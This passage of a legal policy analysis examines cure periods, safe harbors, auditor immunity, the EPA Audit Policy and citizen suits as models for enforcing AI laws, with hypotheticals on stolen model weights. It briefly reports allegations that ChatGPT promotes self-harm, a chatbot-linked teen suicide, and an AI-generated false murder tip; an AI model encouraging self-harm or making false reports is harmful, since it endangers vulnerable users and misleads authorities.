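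Connecticut's reports offer ambiguous evidence on whether a right to cure leads companies to delay compliance. Nearly two years after the act took effect, officials were still finding privacy notices that companies hadn't updated for years. Some companies may have been waiting for a letter, as the economic argument predicts, while others may never have learned about the law. Officials kept finding faulty notices after the right to cure ended in January 2025, which suggests that the right wasn't the only cause. But they had announced only one settlement under the act by early 2026, so a company could still have thought that waiting was worth the risk.

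### Why many states let the right expire

| Law | Cure period | When the mandatory right ends |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy act | 30 days | January 2023 |
| Connecticut privacy act | 60 days | January 2025 |
| Oregon privacy act | 30 days | January 2026 |
| New Jersey privacy act | 30 days | July 2026 |
| Colorado AI act | 60 days | January 2030 |
| Texas privacy act | 30 days | No end date |
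| Texas AI act | 60 days | No end date |

In Delaware, Minnesota, Montana and New Hampshire, the right to cure was also set to end between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law. Oregon's officials described their cure letters as "learning opportunities". If the cure period is meant for learning a new law, a company that still has no proper privacy notice after eighteen months has had enough time, and the state should be able to penalize it without another warning.

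Supporters of a permanent right can reasonably answer that a company founded in 2028 will be as new to Oregon's law as older companies were in 2024, and that legislatures keep adding duties. The high response rates also suggest to them that a letter usually achieves what the state wants. But the regulator can still send the new company a letter after the right expires.

Regulators have continued to send letters. Connecticut had sent three rounds of privacy-notice letters by April 2025 and five by early 2026. In August 2025 it joined California and Colorado in writing to businesses that seemed to ignore automatic requests to stop selling people's data. The states asked these businesses to comply immediately, though none of the three still had to offer a cure under its privacy law. The Oregon Department of Justice told companies in its *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2025) to expect other methods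 after the deadline, including formal demands for information. Companies that make honest mistakes are therefore no longer guaranteed a chance to cure them, but they may well still get a warning.

### Texas

Texas kept the right to cure in its privacy law and then put a longer cure period in its AI act. According to *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026), the state had sued nobody under the AI act and collected no penalties by early June. No cure notice under the act appears to have become public in 2026. The attorney general may have sent notices privately, and a company that cured would have had little reason to announce it.

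Attorney General Ken Paxton has used older laws against technology companies. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) describes the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act as a key tool in this campaign. On October 23, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The state alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT promotes self-harm and that OpenAI misrepresents its safety. The petition relies on the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a children's online safety law, not on the AI act, according to *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

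The 60-day wait may have been one reason Texas avoided the AI act, but it probably wasn't the main one. Under that act, the state would have to prove that OpenAI intended to encourage self-harm, and Driscoll points out that deception is easier to prove.

Defenders of cure periods could argue that Texas sensibly combines a lenient AI law for most companies with a tougher law for serious cases. But if a developer made no promises about its security and then lost its model weights, Texas might be unable to bring a deception case.

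Texas may reconsider its approach. In November voters elected a new governor and attorney general who have promised more regulation and consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. The legislature next meets in 2027.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines a temporary grace period with a lasting requirement to warn. The ministry in charge has said that even during the grace period it may investigate exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. The grace period applies to all companies, whether or not an official has found them in violation. Companies that expect it to end after a year can't rely on it beyond then, whereas a Texas company can count on 60 days to fix a violation after a notice in any year.

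Even after the grace period, a company that breaks the rules on high-impact AI, which covers uses such as health care and hiring, will risk a fine only if it ignores a corrective order. The fine is also small, so a large company would have little financial reason to comply before the ministry noticed the violation.

South Korea handles delay better than Texas does, because its act lets the ministry order a company to stop a violation without first waiting 60 days. If a hospital's AI system were giving patients dangerous advice, the ministry could order the company to stop breaking the safety rules before more patients were harmed.

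## Safe harbors for companies that test, disclose and follow standards

A right to cure protects a company that hides a security flaw as much as one that reports it. A safe harbor can treat the two differently, because a company must qualify for it before enforcement begins.

To earn a safe harbor, a company may have to follow a standard, find its own violation, disclose it, or pass an outside audit, and some laws combine these conditions. The simplest kind relies on rules the company must already obey. For example, the Texas AI act treats a federally insured bank as complying with the act's ban on discrimination if the bank complies with banking law. For irreversible harm, it also matters whether the protection continues after someone has been hurt.

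### Texas

Under the act the Texas Legislature passed, a company "may not be found liable" if it discovers its violation through testing, through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Testing includes red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults.

An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risk. The act names one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose frameworks are voluntary. The other routes don't require a framework, so a company that follows none could base its defense on a single test or a customer's emailed complaint.

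The company doesn't have to report or correct what it finds, and the act makes no exception for serious harm. Suppose a manager at a staffing company has its hiring software adjusted to reject applicants over 50. The head office discovers this in a routine test, after the software has rejected 300 people. The company could argue that it isn't liable even if it tells none of them and leaves the software running. A court might well reject that argument, but it would have to read into the act a duty to correct that the text doesn't contain.

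Texas's defense for companies whose own tests find a violation matters most when the harm can't be repaired. The attorney general can sue only if the company hasn't cured the violation within 60 days, so a company that has fixed the problem seldom needs another defense. Companies need this one mainly when they have refused to fix the problem or are accused of an "uncurable" violation. The defense therefore lets some companies escape the state's highest penalties, which are for uncurable violations.

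The defense may not come up often, because most of the Texas bans depend on intent. A company that builds an app to make illegal images can't plausibly claim that it learned through testing that the app makes them.

### Publishing documents: the RISE Act

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their products to serve clients. Her office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use the tools responsibly. The bill was meant to take effect in December 2025 but was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

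Before deploying a product, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the training data, tests and limitations, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to clearly document the product's known failures for professionals.

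In return, the developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors unless it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. The bill's definition of an error includes false output that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm, so the immunity covers ordinary carelessness, even when the error causes a death.

Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its medical software confuses two drugs with similar names. It has 30 days to update its documents. If a patient dies because of the mistake on March 20, the developer keeps its immunity unless waiting was reckless. If it still hasn't updated the documents on April 10 and another patient dies because the doctor didn't know about the problem, the developer can be liable for that death. The developer only has to update the documents, so it could meet this duty without repairing the software.

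Both families could still sue the doctor, which seems reasonable if the doctor ignored a published warning. But the first patient's doctor had no warning to read, and if she was careful too, the family may have nobody to sue.

### Publishing documents: the Illinois bill

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill better known as SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model causes or materially enables. It must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

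The developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until it released the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol could be a redacted, high-level summary. It had to describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights, but the bill set no minimum level of security. A developer that had produced a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. A developer could skip both the protocol and the report if it didn't foresee a material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

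A developer that met these conditions would have been liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Suppose a developer releases a model on its website and later guards the weights carelessly, and a thief uses them to make a nerve agent that kills 200 people. The developer would still have been protected, because it had to follow its protocol only before the release. If the nerve agent had killed or seriously injured only 99 people, the bill wouldn't have protected the developer at all.

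*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. An Anthropic official called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that the law typically holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thought the bill's requirements were far too weak to justify near-total protection.

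Weil's objection seems right. Some limit on liability is defensible, since no developer can insure itself against an unlimited loss, but a cap on damages would provide that limit and still leave the developer with something to lose.

The state senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo outside audits (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

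### Immunity for auditors

One weakness of the Illinois proposal was that nobody had to check whether a developer's protocol was any good. An outside audit addresses this, but an auditor who approves a model that later causes a catastrophe might also face lawsuits.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the developer adequately controls catastrophic risks. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order.

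If a catastrophic risk of a model materializes, the licensed auditor that assessed the model would be immune from suits over the resulting losses. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by the auditor's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. As a matter of law, an auditor that complied with its obligations and all applicable rules would not have committed willful misconduct. Someone who lost a factory but wasn't hurt would have no claim against the auditor, even for willful misconduct.

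Plaintiffs also couldn't demand the auditor's documents until the court had resolved any motion to dismiss. The best evidence of willful misconduct is probably in those documents, so many families would struggle to defeat such a motion.

This immunity therefore applies even when harm is irreversible, and catastrophes are the reason for having it. It has a better justification than the Illinois proposal. An auditing firm with 40 employees can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and careful experts might choose other work if one mistake could bankrupt the firm. The immunity also covers only the auditor, so a good report wouldn't protect the developer from a lawsuit.

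However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that finds too many problems may lose a client. The threat of a lawsuit would counter that pressure, but the bill relies instead on rules against conflicts of interest and on the auditor's license. The auditor loses its license if models it verified do not adequately control catastrophic risk, unless it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This sensibly encourages auditors to report problems in writing. Making them liable for carelessness, with damages capped at perhaps a year's fees, would strengthen the incentive without driving every auditor away.

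### The EPA Audit Policy

Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a safe harbor for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Its penalties usually have one part to recover what the company saved by breaking the law and another, which the agency calls the gravity-based part, to punish the company.

Suppose a factory saves $80,000 by delaying the purchase of a filter, and the gravity-based part of its penalty would be $200,000. If the factory meets all nine conditions of the Audit Policy, EPA waives the $200,000 but can still collect the $80,000. If the factory meets every condition except the one on systematic discovery, it owes a quarter of the $200,000, or $50,000, and possibly the $80,000 as well.

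| Condition | What the company must do or show |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system. |
| Voluntary discovery | It didn't find the violation through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law required. |
| Prompt disclosure | It tells EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law requires. |
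| Independent discovery | It discovers and discloses the violation before a regulator would probably have found it, alone or through someone else's complaint. |
| Correction | It corrects the violation and remedies any harm, in most cases within 60 days of discovery. |
| Prevention | It takes steps to prevent a recurrence. |
| No repeat violations | It had no closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five. |
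| No excluded violation | The violation didn't cause serious actual harm, may not have presented an imminent and substantial endangerment, and didn't breach an order or consent agreement. |
| Cooperation | It gives EPA the information needed to apply the policy. |

The 60 days start when the company discovers the violation, whereas a cure period starts when the state gives notice. A company discovers a violation when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that one may have occurred, so managers can't gain time by failing to read an engineer's email. A company that breaks the law on purpose has presumably discovered the violation on the first day, so it can't save money for years and then claim the safe harbor by confessing.

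The original policy gave companies only ten days to disclose violations. EPA extended this in 2000 after 53 of the first 274 disclosures arrived late, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. Since 2015, companies have submitted most disclosures through an online system. The system automatically resolves some failures to file reports under a hazardous chemicals law, without a penalty, and EPA checks a sample of these. For other violations, the company gets only an acknowledgment. If EPA later considers taking action, it then decides whether the company qualifies for a reduced penalty.

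The policy separates whether a company can correct a violation from whether the violation did serious harm, while the Texas AI act treats these as one question. Some violations are impossible to correct but harmless, such as missing a deadline to do something before selling a property. EPA (2021) explains that a company can still qualify in such cases if it takes whatever remedial steps remain and prevents a recurrence. A company that caused serious harm can't qualify, however quickly it corrects the violation. For AI laws, whether a violation did serious harm is a better test than whether it is "curable". A developer that filed a safety report three weeks late can't file it on time, but it shouldn't face a penalty meant for irreversible harm.

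The exclusion also covers a violation that "may have presented" an imminent danger, even if nobody was hurt. Suppose a developer finds that it left the weights of a dangerous model on an unprotected server for a week, but nobody copied them. An AI regulator that applied the exclusion strictly would refuse to reduce the penalty, so the developer might not report the kind of near miss that regulators most need to hear about.

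Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to EPA between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. One case involved a release that forced the surrounding community to evacuate, and another involved an employee's death. The low number could mean that EPA interprets the exclusion for such cases narrowly, or that companies with serious accidents don't apply because they know they won't qualify.

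### Why a confession can earn a lower penalty

The economic case for such policies comes from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They showed that a state can lower the penalty for violators who report themselves, without weakening the incentive to obey the law.

In the earlier security example, the state catches one violator in five and fines it $50 million. A violator that stays silent therefore pays $10 million on average. If the state fines violators that report themselves $9.9 million, reporting becomes slightly cheaper than silence. Breaking the law still costs almost as much, so companies have almost the same reason to obey it. The state doesn't have to investigate violators that come forward, and they pay a known amount instead of risking the $50 million fine.

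Neither benefit depends on undoing the harm, so the argument supports some reduction in penalties even when the harm is irreversible. But the reduction must be no larger than the chance of escaping detection justifies. If violators that report themselves face no penalty, they pay only for the later fix and lose most of their incentive to take care, as they do under an unconditional right to cure.

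The state gains little by rewarding a confession after a chemical plant explodes, because everyone finds out anyway. A confession is much more valuable after a theft of model weights, which can happen without anyone outside the company noticing. If the state discovers half of all thefts, the penalty in the example has to exceed $320 million to make early security worthwhile. Suppose it is $330 million. A developer that stays silent after a theft then expects to pay $165 million, so the state could encourage prompt reporting by lowering the penalty to $162 million for developers that report. Each year, a developer that skimps on security would face a 1 percent chance of paying $162 million and a 20 percent chance of having to spend $2 million on security after a notice. Its expected cost would be $2.02 million a year, slightly more than the $2 million it would spend on security from the start.

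Compared with this result, EPA is lenient toward companies whose violations did little harm and harsh toward those whose violations did a lot. A 75 percent reduction fits a violation that the agency would otherwise catch about a quarter of the time, and waiving the whole gravity-based part of the penalty goes beyond what the theory supports unless detection is very unlikely. EPA makes up for some of this by recovering what companies saved by not complying. *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) says EPA keeps the power to do so because it encourages companies to comply on time and protects law-abiding companies from competitors that cut costs by breaking the law.

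A company that caused serious harm gets no penalty reduction under the policy, so it has less reason to report. EPA's ordinary penalty rules may still give it some credit for good faith. Many people would find it unjust for a company to get a large reduction after killing someone, and the economic model leaves this out.

### What companies did under the policy

About 670 organizations had disclosed possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999, and the number of disclosures had risen every year. In EPA's survey of companies that had used the policy, 88 percent said they would use it again. That isn't surprising, since they had chosen to join a program that reduces penalties. The figure also doesn't show whether the environment got cleaner.

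*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by the legal scholar Jodi Short and the management scholar Michael Toffel, examines how enforcement, state laws and community pressure relate to facilities' use of the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. A promise of leniency therefore helps, but companies also seem to need a reason to fear staying silent.

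A mandatory right to cure removes much of that fear. If a legislature copied the Audit Policy into a law like Texas's, a company that reported itself might have to repay what it saved by not complying, while a company that waited for a notice letter could keep those savings. The safe harbor would attract few disclosures unless the legislature also limited the right to cure.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that these facilities went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. The improvement suggests that the lighter scrutiny was justified. But a manager who decides to disclose may already have decided to clean up, so the policy may have caused only part of the improvement.

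Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a history of poor compliance. An explicit threat of sanctions when a facility made its promise also seemed to make it less likely to follow through, so close monitoring and explicit threats may work differently.

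In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), the economist Sarah Stafford combined hazardous-waste enforcement records with disclosures under the Audit Policy. Facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later, and the benefit was greater for those with poor compliance records. Facilities that inspectors visited often were also more likely to disclose. A company could therefore abuse the policy by reporting a minor violation, such as a mislabeled drum, to make inspectors less likely to find a more serious one. Stafford's data can't establish how many companies disclosed for this reason.

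A developer might try the same trick on an AI regulator, reporting a string of late documents to seem candid while saying nothing about its poor security. The regulator can guard against this by continuing to inspect companies that disclose.

In December 2025, EPA told its staff to make compliance, rather than aggressive enforcement, the main goal of civil cases (Fish and Walkley, 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*). *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* argues that the Audit Policy remains important under this approach. If Short and Toffel's findings still hold, though, companies that expect fewer enforcement cases will have less reason to disclose.

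### Paperwork and testing

Critics object that safe harbors reward companies for producing documents. The Illinois bill deserved this criticism, since a developer could have earned protection from liability for mass deaths by publishing a summary of its own procedures. The RISE Act requires more detail, but a developer can accurately describe a dangerous product without making it safer.

The best reply is that testing creates evidence against the company that does it. Suppose two developers sell similar chatbots, but only one tests whether its chatbot encourages self-harm. That developer finds that it sometimes does and starts working on a fix. If a user dies before the fix is ready, the family's lawyer can show the jury a report proving that the developer knew. The other developer can truthfully say that it didn't know. Laws that deny companies the chance to cure knowing violations, such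 as Colorado's, add to this disadvantage.

Anthropic's false murder tip is an example of this problem. The police criticized the company for reporting the tip late, but it might have avoided that criticism if it had never searched its test logs.

Companies say that the risk of penalties affects how much they test. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which EPA cites, more than half of respondents said they would expand their environmental audits if they got lower penalties for violations they found and corrected. Companies would benefit from lower penalties, so they had an obvious reason to give that answer. Over 90 percent of those already conducting audits said they did so partly to find violations before inspectors did, so the prospect of enforcement also encouraged them to test.

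Some American states went further and made environmental audits privileged, so a company can keep them out of court. EPA strongly opposes such laws because they hide evidence of serious violations from both the state and the people harmed. As a compromise, it does not routinely request audit reports, but it keeps the right to seek information when it has independent evidence of a violation. Some in industry still want more protection. An analysis on Mondaq criticized the December 2025 memo partly for lacking an audit privilege.

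The fear of creating evidence justifies protecting a company that finds a flaw and fixes it before anyone gets hurt. It is a much weaker argument for the Texas defense, which doesn't require a fix, and it doesn't justify immunity from victims' claims. An AI law could follow EPA's example by waiving the punitive part of a penalty when a developer finds weak security through its own tests, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 days of finding it. If someone had already stolen the weights, reporting the theft promptly would reduce the developer's penalty but not eliminate it. Twenty-one days would be too long for reporting a theft, since police may be able to seize the thief's laptop only in the first few hours. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours.

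Such a safe harbor would cover less over time if legislatures made more testing mandatory. EPA does not reduce penalties for violations found through legally required monitoring, on the principle that companies shouldn't be rewarded for doing their duty. Under the same rule, a developer would get no reduction for a flaw found in a compulsory test, and might be tempted to make that test as undemanding as the law allowed. A regulator could respond by specifying the compulsory tests in detail, or by giving partial credit for serious flaws that a developer found by testing more rigorously than required.

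## Private lawsuits and the notice they require

Under most American AI laws, only the state attorney general can sue. If that office is short of lawyers or friendly to the company, even a well-drafted exception for irreversible harm may go unused. A legislature can guard against this by letting private people sue as well, and it can require them to give notice first, as Congress has done in environmental law since 1970.

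### What private suits add and what they cost

Victims often learn of a violation before any official does. Senator Edmund Muskie argued in 1970 that even a well-staffed and well-meaning agency couldn't watch for every violation of the Clean Air Act (quoted in Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*, 2021).

Private suits can also compensate the people who were hurt, whereas a civil penalty goes to the state, and the sums can be much larger. According to The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps*, the federal securities regulator fined the sportswear company Under Armour $9 million for misleading investors about its sales growth. Investors whose own case had failed used the regulator's findings to revive it, and settled for $434 million. They needed the public investigation to revive their case, and a confidential cure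 letter would have given them nothing to use.

Once a case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. This can reveal violations that outsiders cannot see, such as poor security for model weights. But a plaintiff needs some evidence to get that far, and a settlement may keep what she finds confidential.

Private suits under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 can become very expensive. The legislature passed the act partly because the harm is irreversible, finding that a person whose fingerprint or face scan is compromised has "no recourse". The act lets people sue, without any cure period, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. The state's supreme court held in 2019 that they needn't show any injury beyond the violation itself, and in 2023 that every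 unlawful scan is a new violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees scanned their fingers to see their pay stubs, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. A company facing damages that large may settle even a weak case. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans.

Lawyers' fees can also influence which violations end up in court. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes how a few environmental groups and law firms in California repeatedly sue over industrial stormwater. A company that loses such a suit may have to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun doubt that fees have much influence nationally, because there is little evidence that fees can support even a nonprofit.

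A more basic objection is that legislatures often write broad rules and expect officials to enforce them selectively. Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, argued that private plaintiffs may enforce such rules too strictly, and that agencies should have more say over when private people can sue. An AI regulator with that power could allow private suits over weight security or image generators, but handle late paperwork itself.

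### What the AI laws leave to other law

None of the main state AI laws gives injured outsiders a new right to sue. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets only the attorney general seek its penalties, although employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The text published by the New York State Senate rules out a private right of action, but its section on violations doesn't require the attorney general to wait for a cure.

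Illinois's frontier AI law also creates no private right of action. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* does not change existing rights and remedies, so someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence.

A victim suing under general law may want to use a company's breach of an AI statute as evidence of negligence. Many courts allow this with other safety statutes, such as when a driver runs a red light. Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) may prevent this, because it provides that the chapter is no "basis for" a private right of action over a violation of the chapter "or any other law". A company could argue that this keeps the violation out of a negligence case. A victim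 could answer that she already has a right to sue for negligence and is only using the statute to show what reasonable care requires.

Colorado does more to help people who sue under existing law. Complying with the act published by the Colorado General Assembly is no defense to a claim under another law. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between the developer and the company that used the system. A contract generally can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a large developer can't simply pass the cost of its mistakes to small employers. But the developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for.

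### Sixty days' notice in environmental law

A citizen suit is a private lawsuit to enforce a public environmental law. Under the Clean Water Act's section *Citizen suits* in the U.S. Code, anyone whose interests a violation may harm can ask a federal court to order a polluter to comply and pay civil penalties. The plaintiff must first notify the polluter, the state and EPA, then wait 60 days, and can't sue if the state or EPA is already diligently prosecuting the polluter in court. The penalties go to the Treasury. Citizen suits generally don't provide damages, but *Citizen suit enforcement* explains that plaintiffs can add claims for damages under ordinary tort law.

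Congress didn't make citizens wait in every case.

| Law | Usual wait after notice | When a citizen can sue immediately after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | 60 days | Violations of toxic-pollutant standards or of performance standards for new sources, such as new factories |
| Clean Air Act | 60 days | Violations of certain standards for hazardous air pollutants, or of certain EPA orders |
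| Hazardous-waste law | 60 days for violations, 90 for dangerous waste | Violations of the rules on hazardous waste |
| Endangered Species Act | 60 days | Some suits against the government over an emergency that puts a species at significant risk |

The endangered-species exception mainly helps people force the government to perform its duty to protect a species. A group that wants to stop a developer from bulldozing a nesting site still has to wait out the notice period.

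Most of these exceptions depend on the type of violation, which a court can usually identify at the start of a case. Nobody has to decide whether the violation is "curable", as a Texas court must when it sets a penalty. An AI law could similarly list the violations that need no waiting period, starting with failures to secure dangerous models.

Courts strictly enforce the wait where it applies. In *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989), which the O'Connor Institute reproduces, dairy farmers sued over pollution from a neighboring county landfill. They had notified the county a year before suing, but not EPA or the state, so the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed even though they had won at trial. The farmers had warned that waiting 60 days could allow irreparable damage. The Court replied that Congress had already addressed that danger by writing exceptions for certain cases.

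The Clean Water Act makes citizens wait 60 days before suing so that the government can act first, and EPA can issue an order or go to court during that time. Under Texas's AI act, the government itself has to wait, and nobody else can enforce the act in the meantime.

### Violations that are already over

The Clean Water Act allows citizens to sue a polluter "alleged to be in violation". In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court considered whether this included a company whose violations had stopped. Gwaltney, a Virginia meatpacker, had repeatedly exceeded its permit limits between 1981 and 1984. It installed new equipment, and its last reported violation came in May 1984, about a month before two environmental groups sued.

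The Court held that citizens can't sue over violations that are wholly in the past. They must allege in good faith that the violation is continuous or intermittent, meaning that the polluter will probably do it again. The Court based this partly on the notice rule. Notice gives the company a chance to comply fully and make a suit unnecessary, and the Court thought this would be pointless if citizens could sue over past violations anyway. The 60 days therefore work much like a cure period.

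Congress responded in 1990, but only in the Clean Air Act. Citizens can now sue a company for past violations of that act if there is evidence that the violation was repeated. The rule still does not cover a factory that releases poison gas only once, however many people it harms.

*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) shows how a company can use the notice period to escape a suit. A Chicago steel company had failed for years to file required reports on its hazardous chemicals. When an environmental group sent a notice, the company filed all the overdue reports before the group could sue. The Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing, the personal stake that the Constitution requires of anyone suing in federal court. The Court reasoned that the reports were now on file and that a penalty paid to the Treasury would not remedy any harm to the group's members.

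The Court was more generous to plaintiffs in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Laidlaw ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina and exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. After it received a citizens' notice, it asked the state to sue it, and its own lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. Laidlaw settled with the state for $100,000 on the last day before the citizens could sue. The trial judge refused to count this as diligent prosecution and let the citizens' case continue. He imposed a penalty of $405,800, well below the $1.1 million he found Laidlaw had gained by not complying.

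The Supreme Court held that the citizens had standing, even though the judge had found no proven harm to the environment. They had stopped swimming and fishing in the river because they reasonably feared the mercury. A penalty would help them by deterring a company that was still breaking the law when they sued. Stopping after the suit begins also doesn't end the case unless it is clear that the violation won't recur. A company that stops during the 60 days may therefore owe nothing, while one that stops a week after the suit begins can still face a penalty.

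These rules make reasonable sense for a factory that pollutes a river every week, since the main point of suing is to stop future pollution, but they don't suit a single irreversible act. Suppose an AI law let citizens sue any developer "in violation" of a duty to secure its model weights, after 60 days' notice. If a thief copied the weights and the developer fixed the flaw within a month of the notice, the violation would be over under *Gwaltney* and nobody could sue. The 1990 wording might not help either. Plaintiffs could argue that each day of poor security was a separate violation, but the developer would say there was one flaw and one theft.

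Hazardous-waste law offers a better model. It lets citizens sue anyone who has contributed to the past or present handling of waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. They can sue even if the dumping ended decades ago, as long as the waste is still dangerous. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to let a restaurant owner recover the cost of cleaning up oil-contaminated soil under this provision, because the danger had passed before he sued. Stolen weights, however, remain dangerous even after the developer improves its security. A similar AI provision would let a court order the developer to help limit the damage for as long as the stolen model remained dangerous.

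A right to damages would also avoid the problem in *Steel Co.*, because the money would go to the person who was hurt. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, and some are more open to people who sue in the public interest.

### Whether private suits replace public ones

If a regulator enforces less whenever citizens sue, private suits may add little enforcement overall. Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tested this on citizen suits under the Clean Water Act. The study covered 54 cases against publicly owned sewage treatment plants, according to Adelman and Reilly-Diakun.

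Langpap and Shimshack used differences in the judicial setting to estimate how citizen suits affect regulators, because a simple comparison could have been misleading. Citizens may sue mainly where regulators are already doing little, which would make it look as though the suits had caused the inactivity. If the judicial differences make citizens more or less likely to sue but don't otherwise affect what regulators do, any related change in regulators' behavior probably comes from the suits.

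They found that citizen suits led regulators to monitor more but impose significantly fewer sanctions. This fits the theoretical model in *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007), in which a regulator relies more on citizens as the penalty it expects them to win goes up.

Whether that trade is good depends on the harm. More monitoring is especially valuable when harm is irreversible. But sewage plants discharge every day and have to report what they discharge, which gives citizens and regulators a record to check. An AI developer's security produces no such public record, so the finding may not apply to AI developers.

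Private suits may also be too rare to change much. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun examined environmental litigation from 2001 to 2016 and found that only 18 percent of citizen suits were against private companies and other regulated parties. Most were against the federal government. About 19,000 facilities had permits under the Clean Water Act, and state and federal officials took roughly 10,500 enforcement actions in those years, compared with 170 citizen suits in the Justice Department's records. Those records are incomplete, but even several times as many suits would be a small share of total enforcement.

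Adelman and Reilly-Diakun conclude that citizen suits mainly strengthen enforcement in states that already have strong programs. They cite a study by Mark Ryan that counted 567 Clean Water Act complaints against non-federal defendants between 2007 and 2016. California had 219 of them, New Jersey had one and Michigan had none. An AI law that relied on private suits might have the same weakness, with many cases in San Francisco and few in states whose attorneys general show little interest.

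There is some evidence that citizens choose worthwhile cases. In a study of the Endangered Species Act, Eric Biber and Berry Brosi found that the species citizens had sued to protect were, on average, under greater threat than those the government had chosen itself. But the Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that suits over missed deadlines had forced the Fish and Wildlife Service to postpone other duties. A small AI office could have the same trouble if private groups sued it over every late report.

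### Deaths after chatbot conversations

Families have begun suing AI companies under ordinary product-liability law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had business ties to the company. She alleged that the app was defectively designed and that its makers had failed to warn of its dangers.

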